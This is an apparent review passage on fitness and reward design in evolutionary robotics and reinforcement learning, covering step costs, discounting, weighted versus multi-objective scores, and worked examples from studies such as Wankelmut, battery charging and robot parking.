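With k = 5, the robot needs more than 50 remaining steps to make the move worthwhile if q = 0.9, and more than 500 if q = 0.99. Risk makes the move even less worthwhile. If the robot reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, waiting is always the better choice when p is less than q.

The designer can increase the difference in score between being near the target and being at it. In another experiment, Harvey and colleagues put up a triangle and a rectangle and wanted the robot to approach only the triangle. They tripled the points for nearness within a set distance of the triangle and subtracted points for coming close to the rectangle. A robot just outside that distance scored about a third of what it would score just inside. With q at one third and k = 5, a robot scores more by moving on even with as few as eight steps left. After about 15 generations,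 robots evolved that approached the triangle and avoided the rectangle from all four starting positions. Harvey and colleagues did not run the experiment without tripling the points, so how much the tripling contributed is unknown.

### The Wankelmut task

Hovering can be much more profitable than finishing when reaching the goal changes what counts as a good position. Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, studied such a task, which they named "Wankelmut" after the German word for fickleness. A simulated agent moves along a row of N cells, at most one cell per step. The cells have a quality that rises from almost −1 at one end to almost 1 at the other:

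q(i) = erf(4(i − N/2)/N)

Here i is the cell's number and erf is the Gauss error function, which has an S-shaped curve. The agent should climb until the quality reaches an upper threshold, then descend to a lower threshold, and repeat. It senses only the quality of the cells on its left and right, so it has to remember whether it should be climbing or descending.

Schmickl and colleagues combined three rewards:

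- R_switch = n, the number of correct switches between climbing and descending.
- R_cum = Σ q(P(t))·s(t), added up over all steps, where P(t) is the agent's position and s(t) is 1 when it should be climbing and −1 when it should be descending.
- R_ins = q(P(T))·s(T), the same measure at the final step only.

The fitness was a weighted sum of three terms. Two kinds of network served as controllers, one with layered units and some memory, and one with units whose activity changes continuously over time. Each setting had 30 evolutions of 300 generations, with 150 controllers per population and normally 250 steps per trial.

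In the first tests, which scored only switches, both kinds of network did very well by following a largely fixed back-and-forth path. When Schmickl and colleagues reversed the gradient, these controllers set off in the wrong direction. From then on, the researchers tested each controller on the gradient and its mirror image and used the lower score. The table describes the best controllers under this rule.

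| Score | Best layered network | Best continuous-time network |
|---|---|---|
| R_switch | No lasting response to the gradient | No lasting response to the gradient |
| R_cum | Parked just short of the threshold | Did the same, less effectively |
| 100·R_switch + 0.01·R_ins | Set off correctly and switched once, but never switched back | Zigzagged quickly without responding to the gradient |
| 100·R_switch + 0.01·R_cum | Set off correctly and switched once, but never switched back | Moved back and forth without responding to the gradient |

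Under the purely cumulative score, both kinds of network significantly outscored a hand-written program that performed the task perfectly. Schmickl and colleagues had expected rewarding every step to help, because even a short move in the right direction would add to the score. They call the parking a "cheap trick". They show only the best controllers' paths, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 30 evolutions ended this way.

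An invented example shows why the perfect program scores so badly. An agent starts in the middle of a row of 20 cells, with thresholds at 0.9 and −0.9. If it climbs to the last cell before the upper threshold and stays there, it earns 0.84 per step, or about 208 points in 250 steps. If it goes one cell further, it has to descend, and it loses points for the high quality around it until it passes the middle. It then gains about the same number on the other side. An agent that shuttles perfectly makes 21 switches in 250 steps, but its total stays within about 20 points of zero.

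Adding 100 points per switch removes the incentive to park. With position weighted at 0.01, a robot can earn at most 2.5 points from it over the whole trial, so a single switch is worth at least 40 times as much. The position score still separates controllers that have not yet managed a switch, which gives selection a basis for choosing among them in early generations.

The combined scores still failed to produce the intended behaviour, and parking cannot explain that. One weakness they share is that they count switches regardless of how the agent finds the turning points, so a blind zigzag can score well. Shortening the trial to 56 steps, which was meant to force the agents to respond to their sensors, did not solve this. In a further test on a gradient with its peak in the middle, none of the resulting controllers worked from both ends.

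Schmickl and colleagues suspect that the search is difficult because learning to descend destroys the connections that the network uses to climb. When they started evolution from a hand-built network that solved the task imperfectly, the network improved to optimal behaviour. The layered network could therefore represent the solution, but evolution from random weights did not find it.

### A charger outside the formula

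In Floreano and Mondada's battery experiment, a robot scored V(1 − i) at each step, which is the navigation score without its straightness factor. Its simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and recharged at once when the robot drove onto a black patch under a lamp in one corner. The robot scored nothing on the patch, though it had to keep returning there to stay running. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, and the researchers divided the total score by 150 in either case.

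A robot that spun at full speed in the open and never recharged could therefore score at most 50/150, or 0.33. Floreano and Mondada estimated the highest achievable score in this arena at 0.7, which a robot could reach only by recharging. The formula has no term for the charger, but each visit gives the robot up to 50 more steps to earn points.

The robots earned no points on the charger, and the formula would have given them little incentive to park there even if those steps had counted. A parked robot's battery would never have run down, but the corner was so cramped that speed and clearance were both close to zero. Floreano and Mondada note that the score there would have been almost nothing.

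The controllers evolved for 240 generations over ten days. The best one of the last generation made the robot leave the charger quickly and return when its battery was down to about 10 per cent, with roughly five steps to spare. Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was nearly empty. Returning late helps the score because the steps used on each visit earn nothing.

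The researchers repeated the result from different initial weights in 150 generations, but from a few starting positions the best robot missed the charger, usually by a few millimetres. When the arena contained obstacles from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. When obstacles were added only after the robots had learned to find it, the best ones still succeeded from very few positions, in an experiment that took almost 1,000 hours. The score did little to correct these failures, because a robot that just missed the charger earned no more for the attempt than one that passed far from it.

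## Putting a price on each time step

A standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO, has an exercise about a robot learning to escape a maze. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and the robot aims to collect as much reward as possible in each run. After a while it shows no improvement at escaping, and the reader has to explain why.

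The total is 1 whether the escape takes 20 steps or 20,000, so a robot gains nothing by escaping faster. The runs have no deadline, so even a robot that moves at random will eventually get out of a finite maze and score 1.

One fix is discounting, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the robot takes to earn it. An escape at step t is then worth γ^t. With γ = 0.99, escaping at step 20 is worth 0.82 and escaping at step 60 is worth 0.55. The other fix is to subtract a penalty c for each step, which makes the escape worth 1 − ct. With c = 0.005, the same two escapes are worth 0.90 and 0.70.

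If the outcome of every action is certain, both repairs lead to the shortest route. Koenig (1997) explains in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that they can lead to different routes when outcomes depend on chance.

### Step costs make some learning problems easier

The choice of reward also affects how long a robot takes to find the goal for the first time. Earlier work had concluded that, without an improved algorithm, a learner with no prior knowledge could need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the size of the world. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the rewards or the starting values is enough to avoid this exponential growth.

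One algorithm they analysed, Q-learning, stores a value for each action in each state, which here is a position in the maze. After each move, it replaces the value of the action just taken with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. In the simplest version, the robot always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

If all the values start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, every update before the first arrival replaces a 0 with a 0. The robot therefore keeps no record of what it has tried and moves at random. In a hypothetical corridor of 20 squares, where one action moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start, it needs 20 forward moves in a row to reach the goal, which takes about 2.1 million random moves on average.

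With a penalty of 1 per step, the value of an action drops to −1 as soon as the robot tries it, so untried actions look better. Koenig shows that, in worlds without chance, the number of moves Q-learning then needs to reach the goal grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. Starting all the values at 1 and rewarding only the goal has a similar effect, because discounting lowers the value of each action the robot tries. In a later paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons reduced the number of moves further by letting the robot learn what its actions do or by giving it some knowledge of the layout.

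This advantage doesn't carry over to evolution. Q-learning updates a value after every move, but a genetic algorithm uses only the total for the trial. If every controller in the first generation wanders until the deadline, they all receive the same total penalty and tie.

A penalty of c per time step can even hinder early evolution. If a crash ends the trial, a robot that crashes after 20 steps loses 20c, while one that explores for 100 steps without arriving loses 100c. Until some robot arrives, selection favours the robots that crash soonest. A time bonus avoids this problem because only robots that arrive receive it.

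### How much failure a faster route can justify

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to a goal worth 1. The safe route takes 60 steps and always succeeds. The short route takes 20 steps but fails with probability p, and a failure also ends the run after 20 steps. With a step cost, the average scores are

safe route: 1 − 60c

short route: (1 − p) − 20c

The short route scores higher when p is below 40c. With c = 0.005, it scores higher if it fails less than 20 per cent of the time. With c = 0.0005, it must fail less than 2 per cent of the time.

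Under discounting, the safe route is worth γ^60 and the short one (1 − p)γ^20. The short route wins when

p < 1 − γ^40

With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 33 per cent, so saving 40 steps can make up for failing about one time in three, even though a factor so close to 1 looks like a mild preference for speed. To lower the limit to 2 per cent, the designer would need γ = 0.9995.

Penalising each time step therefore also affects how much risk is worth taking. *Tiered Reward* (2022) approaches reward design through Pareto-optimality, under which one outcome beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Neither route here beats the other by that standard, because one is faster and the other is more reliable, so the values of c and γ determine which is preferred.

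A large penalty for each time step can also make a quick failure score higher than a late arrival. Once c exceeds 0.025, the limit 40c passes 100 per cent, so the short route scores higher even if the robot never reaches the goal that way. Discounting a reward for arrival can't produce this result, because a failure scores 0 and an arrival always scores more than 0.

Discounting is often interpreted as a risk of death, which explains the 33 per cent. A factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the average reward as a 1 per cent chance of the robot dying at each step. The safe route takes 40 more steps than the short one, and a robot with that risk would have a 33 per cent chance of dying during those extra steps.

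Koenig offers another interpretation of discounting, which he considers more widely applicable to robots. Discounting a reward for reaching the goal is equivalent to giving a penalty for each step and then applying a curve that makes the robot seek risk. For example, a route that takes 10 or 110 steps with equal probability has the same average length as one that always takes 60, so a fixed penalty per step gives them equal value. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the uncertain route is worth 0.62 and the predictable one 0.55, even though both always reach the goal.

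### Traps that do not end the run

Failing on the short route ended the run and stopped the penalty for each step, but a robot caught in a trap keeps accumulating it. In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) studied worlds with traps, such as staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones, where reaching the goal often matters most and travel time comes second.

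If some plan can reach the goal, a step cost without discounting guarantees that the plan with the best average reward also reaches it. With discounting, neither a step cost nor a reward at the goal guarantees this.

An example in Koenig's thesis shows why. One plan reaches the goal in a single step half the time and otherwise circles for ever. The other always arrives in three steps. If each step halves the value of arriving, the risky plan averages 0.25 and the reliable one 0.125. An undiscounted penalty for each step reverses the order, because the total penalty of circling for ever has no limit.

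Koenig and Liu's remedy for discounting is to remove some states before looking for the best plan. Koenig describes removing every state from which the robot can't reach the goal, along with every action that might lead to such a state. A designer can do this only with a model of the world that shows where these traps are.

Trials in evolutionary robotics end after a fixed time T, so a trap costs a limited amount and the guarantee no longer holds. If a failure on the short route leaves the robot stuck until the end of the trial, the short route wins when

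p < 40c / (1 + (T − 20)c)

With c = 0.005, the limit is 10.5 per cent in a trial of 200 steps and 1.8 per cent in a trial of 2,000. Lengthening the trial makes the score less tolerant of traps, although the penalty per step stays the same.

### From avoiding danger to choosing the bad exit

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a grid world with four columns and three rows to show how the best behaviour changes with the penalty for each step. An obstacle fills the second square of the middle row. The exit in the top right corner is worth 1, and the exit directly below it is worth −1. The robot starts in the bottom left corner.

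The robot moves in the direction it selects 80 per cent of the time and at right angles to that direction otherwise, according to *Exercise 17.10*, which uses the same movement rule. If the robot hits a wall or the obstacle, it stays where it is.

The table lists the thresholds for the main changes in the best policy, the rule that gives the best move for each square. The thresholds come from solving the equations for this grid with no discounting and a penalty for every move.

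| Step cost | Robot's square | Best move below this cost | Best move above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | Below the bad exit | Down, into the outer wall | Left, away from the exit |
| 0.027 | Left of the bad exit | Left, into the obstacle | Up, towards the good exit |
| 0.085 | Right of the start | Left, the long way round | Right, the short way past the bad exit |
| 0.453 | Below the bad exit | Left, away from the exit | Up, into the bad exit |
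| 0.731 | The start | Up, the way that avoids the bad exit | Right, the way past the bad exit |
| 1.650 | Left of the bad exit | Up, towards the good exit | Right, into the bad exit |

Pushing into the obstacle is the only completely safe move from the square to the left of the bad exit. The robot stays put 80 per cent of the time and slips up or down the rest of the time, but it never slips into the bad exit. It needs 11.3 moves on average to reach the good exit this way. If it drives up instead, it leaves the grid after 2.3 moves on average, but 12 per cent of the time it leaves by the bad exit. Leaving by the bad exit scores 2 points less than leaving by the good one, so driving up loses about 0.25 points on average and saves 9 moves. Driving up becomes worthwhile when the penalty per move exceeds 0.027.

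At the other end of the table, the penalty for each move is larger than the reward for reaching the good exit. From the same square, driving right, into the bad exit, takes 0.93 fewer moves on average than driving up. Once the penalty reaches 1.65 points per move, that saving outweighs the loss of about 1.5 points from using the bad exit more often.

Rewarding the robot for each step has the opposite effect. One case in the exercise gives +3 per step with γ = 0.99. In the 4 by 3 grid, a robot that never left would collect 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 points, far more than either exit is worth. The best policy therefore avoids both exits, much as the Hoppers stood still when they got a bonus for staying upright.

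### When the size of a time bonus matters in evolution

In reinforcement learning, the sizes of c and γ affect the choice of route whenever chance is involved. In evolution, their effect also depends on the selection method. Consider a time bonus with an adjustable weight b:

F = 1 + b(T − t)/T if the robot arrives, otherwise 0

Suppose a trial lasts 100 steps, one controller arrives after 20 and another after 60, and there is no noise. With b = 1, they score 1.8 and 1.4. If they are copied in proportion to fitness, the faster one gets 29 per cent more copies. With b = 0.001, the advantage falls to 0.04 per cent, which is negligible compared with luck.

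Under tournament selection, the faster controller wins every contest between the two, even with b = 0.001, because any b above zero puts their scores in the same order. The size of b doesn't matter under rank selection either. In noiseless trials, a tiny time bonus therefore breaks ties between successful robots as well as a large one. A step cost has the same effect if it is small enough that the latest arrival still outscores every failure.

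When scores are averaged over several noisy trials, the size of the bonus matters. Suppose both controllers now have a one in ten chance of failing each trial, and each gets ten trials. With b = 0.01, the faster controller wins about 66 per cent of tournaments. It wins when both arrive equally often, but loses if the slower one arrives even once more, because one arrival is worth more than all the time saved. With b = 1, the faster controller wins about 96 per cent of tournaments.

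The size of the bonus also determines how unreliable a controller can be and still be favoured by selection. The next table gives the probability that a controller using the short route wins a tournament against one using the safe route. The safe route takes 60 steps and always succeeds, while the short one takes 20 steps and here fails 20 per cent of the time.

| Weight of the time bonus | One trial each | Average of 10 trials | Average of very many trials |
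|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.01 | 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| b = 1 | 80% | 68% | Almost 100% |

If each controller gets one trial, a short-route controller wins whenever it succeeds, whatever the size of the bonus. It would have the advantage in two-controller tournaments even if it failed 49 per cent of the time. In larger tournaments, it can fail more often and still have the advantage. Against six safe controllers, a short-route controller that fails 80 per cent of the time still wins one tournament in five, which is more than the one in seven expected by chance.

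A very small bonus only breaks ties in a noiseless simulator, but with one noisy trial per controller it can favour a fast, unreliable robot over a slower one that always arrives. When the bonus is small, averaging over more trials makes reliability count for more. When b = 1, the short route keeps its advantage even over very many trials, because its average score is 1.44, compared with 1.40 for the safe route.

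The safe route would beat the short one in 83 per cent of tournaments under the lowest-of-eight rule that Cliff and colleagues used, however large the time bonus.

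## Combining arrival, speed and collisions

Most designers want a robot that reaches the goal, does so quickly and avoids hitting walls. To choose which controllers reproduce, they need a rule that takes all three qualities into account. The rule can add the qualities in a weighted sum or multiply them. An arrival-first score counts speed only for robots that reach the goal. Multi-objective selection keeps the qualities separate and looks for a Pareto front, the set of controllers that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

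The table applies each rule to the four invented robots from the first section. Speed is a robot's average speed until it arrives or the trial ends, as a fraction of the maximum. The speeds are 0.80 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.10 for C and 1.00 for D.

| Rule | A: fast, arrives | B: slow, arrives | C: stuck near the goal | D: fast, never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, half the weight on arrival | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
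| Sum, a quarter of the weight on arrival | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Arrival × speed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrival first: 1 + speed if it arrives, otherwise 0 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pareto front of arrival and speed | On the front | Off the front | Off the front | On the front |

Under the weighted sum, robot B, which is slow but arrives, outscores robot D, which is fast but never arrives, only if arrival carries more than a third of the weight. A collision penalty can reverse that order. With equal weights, B leads D by 0.25, but B hit the walls six times, so a penalty of 0.05 per collision puts D ahead.

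The product and the arrival-first score both give D zero, and they rank the robots identically if arrival is scored as yes or no. They differ when the designer replaces arrival with closeness to the goal to help early generations. If D ends its trial halfway to the goal, the product gives it 0.5 × 1.00, the same score as B. An arrival-first score can still use closeness to rank the failures, as long as the best failure scores below the worst success. The two-stage score for Capture the Flag worked this way.

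Multi-objective selection keeps D because no other robot is as fast. B drops out because A also arrives and is faster. Without A in the population, both B and D would be on the Pareto front. If the second objective were arrival time instead of speed, with a failed robot given the full 60 seconds, A would beat D on both objectives and D would drop out too.

### Controllers that no weight can select

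A sum and a product can disagree even when every controller sometimes arrives. Take three invented controllers:

| Controller | Share of trials in which it arrives | Speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Hasty | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The cautious controller has the highest weighted sum when arrival carries more than half the weight, and the hasty one does when it carries less. At exactly half they tie at 0.60, while the middling controller scores 0.55, so no weighting selects the middling one. Multiplying the scores does select it, because for a given sum, a product is largest when the scores are equal. Comparing arrival first selects the cautious controller. All three are on the Pareto front.

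This known weakness of weighted sums arises only where the front bends inwards. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Vito Trianni and Manuel López-Ibáñez concede that fronts in this field often bend outwards. Their experiments, described below, suggest that the search itself is a bigger problem for weighted sums than the shape of the front.

### A tenth of a point per metre

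A weighted sum is easier to judge once its weights are turned into trade-offs. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated modular robots that had to reach target points in a fixed order within 40 seconds. The score was

F = Σ d(Pᵢ, Pᵢ₋₁) + [d(Pₖ₊₁, Pₖ) − d(P_T, Pₖ₊₁)] − 0.1·L

where k is the number of targets reached, d is the distance between two points, P_T is the robot's final position and L is the length of its path. (The middle term follows *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, which prints it more clearly.) The first part adds up the distances between the targets the robot has reached, starting from its starting point P₀. The part in square brackets credits progress towards the next target.

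The first two targets were at (1, −1) and (0, −2), in metres, so each leg was 1.41 metres long. The table shows the scores for some invented trips in which the second target is the last.

| Trip | Distance gained | Path length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets by the shortest path | 2.83 m | 2.83 m | 2.55 |
| Both targets by a path twice as long | 2.83 m | 5.66 m | 2.26 |
| Straight to a point 10 cm short of the second target | 2.73 m | 2.73 m | 2.46 |
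| Straight to the first target, then stops | 1.41 m | 1.41 m | 1.27 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives 5 m in circles and ends where it began | 0 | 5 m | −0.50 |

Doubling the path lowers the score by 0.28 points, while stopping at the first target lowers it by 1.27, more than four times as much. Reaching the targets therefore counts for much more than driving directly. But the score includes no bonus for arrival itself. Although a robot must come within 1 cm of a target to count as having reached it, a robot that stops 10 cm short still outscores one that reaches both targets by the doubled path. Their scores would be equal if the first robot stopped about 31 cm short.

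A fast robot that only circles scores less than one that stands still. A slow robot that arrives scores as well as a fast one, because L measures distance, not time. A robot that takes the shortest path and reaches the second target in the last second of the trial still gets 2.55. Multiplying the terms instead of adding them would penalise detours much more. Success weighted by path length, a common measure in navigation research, would halve the score for a path twice as long as the shortest one, whereas this sum reduces it by 11 per cent.

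Luo and colleagues used the score to compare two kinds of inheritance. Every newborn robot first improved its controller by trying 280 settings. In the "Lamarckian" system its offspring inherited the improved settings, and in the "Darwinian" system they inherited the original ones. They ran each system 20 times, for 30 generations each time. The best Darwinian robots reached about 2.5, close to the ceiling, but the average score of the final population was about 25 per cent higher in the Lamarckian system.

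The 20 best Lamarckian robots also reached both targets much earlier than the best Darwinian ones, judging by how much further they travelled afterwards, although the score did not reward arriving early. The time limit may partly explain this, and inheriting better controllers may also have produced better gaits. Both studies kept the weight of the path-length penalty at 0.1, so they do not show how much the penalty straightened the routes.

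### Thirteen collisions to a crossing

Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) penalised collisions between agents, but not with walls, in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*. Their "animats" are simulated agents on a 32-by-32 grid divided into two rooms with a gate between them. In the standard version, 36 identical animats shared the grid for 500 steps. An animat earned 1 point for passing through the gate and lost 0.075 points for each step on which it shared a cell with another animat.

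An animat lost 0.975 points for thirteen collision steps and 1.05 for fourteen, so between thirteen and fourteen cancelled the point for one crossing. After each rewarded crossing, an animat could not earn another point for 100 steps, which limited the total to 4 points. An animat with the maximum four crossings would lose all 4 points in 54 collision steps, about a ninth of the trial. With more collisions than that, it would score less than an animat that stayed alone in a corner and scored zero.

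The 100-step wait also limits the reward for speed. Once an animat is fast enough to be back at the gate when the next crossing counts, going faster does not raise its score. Moving fast without crossing scores nothing and risks collisions. Each crossing that counts scores a full point, however slow the animat is.

Fischer and colleagues warn that both numbers must be chosen carefully. If the penalty is too low, the animats keep moving through the gate and ignore collisions, and if it is too high, they hardly move. The published experiments compare only two conditions, with and without the penalty, using 30 evolutions of 10,000 generations for each.

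Groups that evolved without the collision penalty scored about as high as animats that evolved alone, which often found an optimal solution. But these groups relied on collisions not lowering their scores, and they did poorly when the experimenters restored the penalty, especially when many animats shared the grid. Groups that evolved with the penalty scored lower during evolution, but their performance dropped less when the group size changed. In groups that performed well, the animats typically followed the walls one behind another, like a swarm.

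In another condition, an animat could not enter an occupied cell, so it lost time instead of points when it collided. Groups that evolved under this rule without a penalty kept some of their performance when the penalty returned, though less in large groups. Physical obstruction had partly replaced the collision term, as in the cluttered arena of Jakobi and colleagues.

Evolving with the penalty or the obstruction also affected how the animats coped with new surroundings. In a test with four rooms, large groups that had evolved with neither did relatively poorly, even though collisions did not count against them in their test. The other groups tended to do better as the number of animats rose. Fischer and colleagues suggest that animats under pressure to notice one another had learned to use their neighbours for guidance.

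A collision penalty can help only if the robot can detect what it is penalised for hitting. Animats never evolved a reasonable score if they could sense walls but not other animats, or if their single sensor could not distinguish the two. Animats that could sense both walls and other animats on three sides did better than the standard ones, which could sense only what was directly ahead.

### Punishing contact and standing still

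A robot that is punished for touching walls can avoid punishment by standing still, so Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, punished both. Her robot, carbot, was a modified toy car 23 cm long that drove in a box of about 120 by 60 cm with a light in one corner. It had to alternate between driving towards the light until its light reading reached a maximum and driving away until the reading reached a minimum. It received negative reinforcement whenever it touched a wall, stood still or failed to follow the light correctly, and positive reinforcement otherwise.

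Collisions were hard to avoid. Each action lasted a second, and a straight move took the car 17.8 cm on average. When it faced across the box, it had room for two such moves. Its turning circle was wider than the short side of the box, and its touch sensors detected obstacles only on contact. The car could not slow down, so it could avoid collisions only by choosing its turns well in advance. Meeden gave the network connections that could carry information from one step to the next, which a purely reactive controller lacks.

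She trained the networks in two ways. An evolutionary algorithm tested each network over an extended period and gave it a single fitness value, while a form of back-propagation adjusted one network's connections after every action. When back-propagation punished an action, it pushed the network towards the opposite output. If a moving car hit a wall, the opposite output included switching off the motor, so punishing contact also taught the car to stand still. The networks soon developed a strong bias towards keeping the motor on, which overcame this problem.

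Meeden found that the two methods had complementary strengths and suggested that a hybrid might work best. She also moved networks from the simulator to the real car and compared the percentage of time each spent being punished. The real car always did better, which she attributed to random noise in the simulator that made the car's movements less predictable than in reality. The percentage of time punished is a more direct measure than a fitness score, although it combines contact, standing still and steering errors in one figure.

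### Protecting the robot from its own evolution

On a real robot, collisions also cost money. Wahby and Hamann, in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, evolved controllers for a car-like Lego robot that had to park parallel to a wall. To park well, it had to drive close to the very walls it was meant to avoid. The score started from an error, which added up several faults:

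E = Σ (P_align + P_stop) + final distances + P_balance + P_crash

F = (E_max − E)²

At each step, the robot received a penalty of P_align for being too far from the wall on its right and P_stop = 0.2 for standing still. At the end, it received penalties for its remaining distances from the walls of the parking slot and for being off centre. A crash added a one-time penalty, P_crash, and ended the trial.

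In simulation, Wahby and Hamann tried eight values of the crash penalty P_crash from 0 to 3, with 50 evolutions for each. Collisions fell steadily as the penalty rose to 1, with little loss in the quality of the best controllers, but each evolution still had more than 400 collisions in its 1,800 trials. Penalties above 1 reduced collisions further, but the best controllers then scored lower. Wahby and Hamann conclude that a designer has to balance protecting the robot against finding good behaviour.

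The lower scores alone do not prove that the robots parked worse, because the score includes the collision penalty. If E_max is 6, a controller with an error of 2 before the penalty scores 16 if it doesn't crash. If it does crash, it scores 9 with a penalty of 1 and only 1 with a penalty of 3, even though it drives the same way in both cases. If the best controllers never crashed, the fall in their scores reflects poorer parking. Measuring their final positions separately would show whether they parked worse.

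The balance between the penalties could also favour crashing. When P_crash was 0.4, as in two of the three experiments on the real robot, standing still for three steps, or less than a fifth of a second, drew a larger penalty than a crash. A crash also spared the robot further penalties for poor alignment. For example, a robot whose right-hand sensor would have read 30 cm for another 50 steps avoided 2.25 points of error by crashing at once. The same problem arose with step costs, where a robot that fails quickly can outscore one that keeps trying.

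The printed formula squares the gap between E_max and the error, which is safe only if no error can exceed E_max. A robot that stayed still for all 75 steps would have an error of at least 15 and score at least (6 − 15)² = 81, far more than the 36 points for perfect parking. The reported scores are much lower than 81, so the program presumably treated large errors differently.

Three experiments then ran on the real robot, with ten evolutions each:

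| Task | Trials per evolution | Average collisions per evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse into a long slot | 150 | 81 |
| Reverse into a short slot | 150 | 88 |
| Drive forwards into a short slot | 300 | 144 |

The robots evolved workable parking manoeuvres, but about half of all trials ended in a collision. A fitness penalty protects hardware slowly, because it lowers a controller's chance of reproducing only after a crash, and the random controllers of the first generation crash often whatever the penalty. Wahby and Hamann describe two other options. A designer can limit the robot's acceleration, which makes crashes gentler but rules out some efficient manoeuvres, or add a separate program that stops the motors when a collision looks likely. That program needs reliable sensors that cover the robot's surroundings well, and Wahby and Hamann planned to compare it with the penalty in later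 work.

### What separate objectives found in a maze

Trianni and López-Ibáñez tested whether evolution does better when the designer doesn't weight the objectives. They simulated a wheeled robot in a looping maze modelled on Floreano and Mondada's corridor and split the familiar score into two objectives, one rewarding fast, straight driving and the other rewarding distance from obstacles. They compared three methods: the product of the two at each time step, a weighted sum with five different weights, and multi-objective selection. Multi-objective selection ranked controllers by hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible results a set of solutions outperforms. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stayed the same, and each condition had 20 runs.

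As intended, the product yielded controllers that scored well on both objectives at once, and where both scores were high it beat multi-objective selection. But the robots explored poorly. They drove fast until they met a wall, then spun quickly on the spot, always in the same direction. Turning the same way whichever way the circuit bent saved time, but it left the robots trapped in parts of the circuit. None of the controllers evolved with the product visited as much as 20 per cent of the maze.

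In the original experiment, by contrast, the best Kheperas completed laps under a similar product. Several differences between the set-ups could matter. The original score penalised gentle curves more heavily, the Khepera's network had a short memory while the simulated robot's was purely reactive, and the simulated robot started at random positions. So a score that produced good navigation on one robot can produce poor navigation on another.

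The weighted sum was sensitive to its weights. Equal weights gave results much like the product's. With 60 per cent or more on driving, just 10 percentage points higher, evolution mainly found fast robots that did not avoid obstacles. With 20 per cent on driving and 80 per cent on clearance, the robots kept away from obstacles but did not navigate.

Multi-objective selection produced four kinds of robot. Some were fast and ignored obstacles, some avoided obstacles but went nowhere, and some spun away from walls, like the robots evolved with the product. The fourth kind followed the nearest wall at a steady distance. These wall-followers were somewhat slower but explored the maze very well, and multi-objective selection produced them much more often than the weighted sums did.

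Neither objective measured exploration, so Trianni and López-Ibáñez identified the best explorers after evolution by measuring how much of the maze each robot covered. The method succeeded because it preserved slower robots long enough for a designer to notice that they were better at the real task. Selecting for coverage might have produced these robots directly, as it produced robots that completed the rectilinear labyrinth in the study by Wales and colleagues. The maze experiment did not score coverage because its scores used only what a real robot could sense for itself.

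### Groups that stood still and robots that waited alone

The second experiment of Trianni and López-Ibáñez shows how a weighted sum of objectives can reward robots for staying in place. Ten simulated robots had to travel together as a flock. One objective was the distance that the centre of the group moved, and the other was how close together the robots were at the end. A group that stays huddled in one place already scores well on closeness. If the robots start moving to gain distance, they drift apart and score worse on closeness until they learn to move in the same direction.

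When movement and staying together had equal weight, evolution often produced a tight group that did not move. Some runs ended this way even with 80 per cent of the weight on movement. Multi-objective selection can keep a group that moves further but holds together less well, so evolution can progress beyond the stationary group. Every multi-objective run produced some groups that were reasonably good at both.

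The third experiment dealt with the bootstrap problem. Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons, and a beacon went off only when enough robots stood near it at the same time. Random controllers almost never manage this. The experimenters added a second objective that rewarded robots for visiting many beacons, which makes chance meetings more likely. When a beacon needed two robots, the extra objective did not substantially change the number switched off. When it needed three, most runs with only the original objective stayed near zero for a long time, while every run with both objectives found a good solution.

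Adding visits to the score instead might have favoured robots that rushed from beacon to beacon without waiting for a partner. With separate objectives, such robots help early on, and the designer can ignore visits when choosing the final controller.

Separate objectives do not always perform better. Capi (2007), whose study Trianni and López-Ibáñez review, evolved a robot to guard another robot and collect objects. Weighted sums and multi-objective selection performed about equally well, although the sums needed a new evolutionary run for each set of weights. Trianni and López-Ibáñez also accept that a single score is more powerful when the designer has a good one, because evolution can concentrate on it. They expect longer runs to close the gap but did not test this.

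### Does each added term impose the designer's solution?

Every fitness term beyond arrival adds an assumption about how the task should be done. The parking score contains several. Its alignment penalty requires the robot to stay close to the wall on its right throughout, not just at the end, to avoid losing fitness. In the short-slot experiments, Wahby and Hamann also penalised extra changes of steering or direction. They allowed one change without penalty for reversing in and five for driving in forwards, which requires some shunting. To set those limits, they had to know roughly what the solution would look like. A robot that parked effectively in an unusual way would still have been penalised for every extra change.

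Using separate objectives partly addresses this objection, because the designer no longer has to decide, for example, how many seconds a collision is worth before seeing what the robots can do. Critics reply that the designer must still pick one controller in the end, so the arbitrary choice is only postponed. Trianni and López-Ibáñez call this a "feeble argument". The designer now chooses after evolution, from a limited set of controllers with measurable strengths and weaknesses, and researchers usually test several evolved controllers before choosing one anyway.

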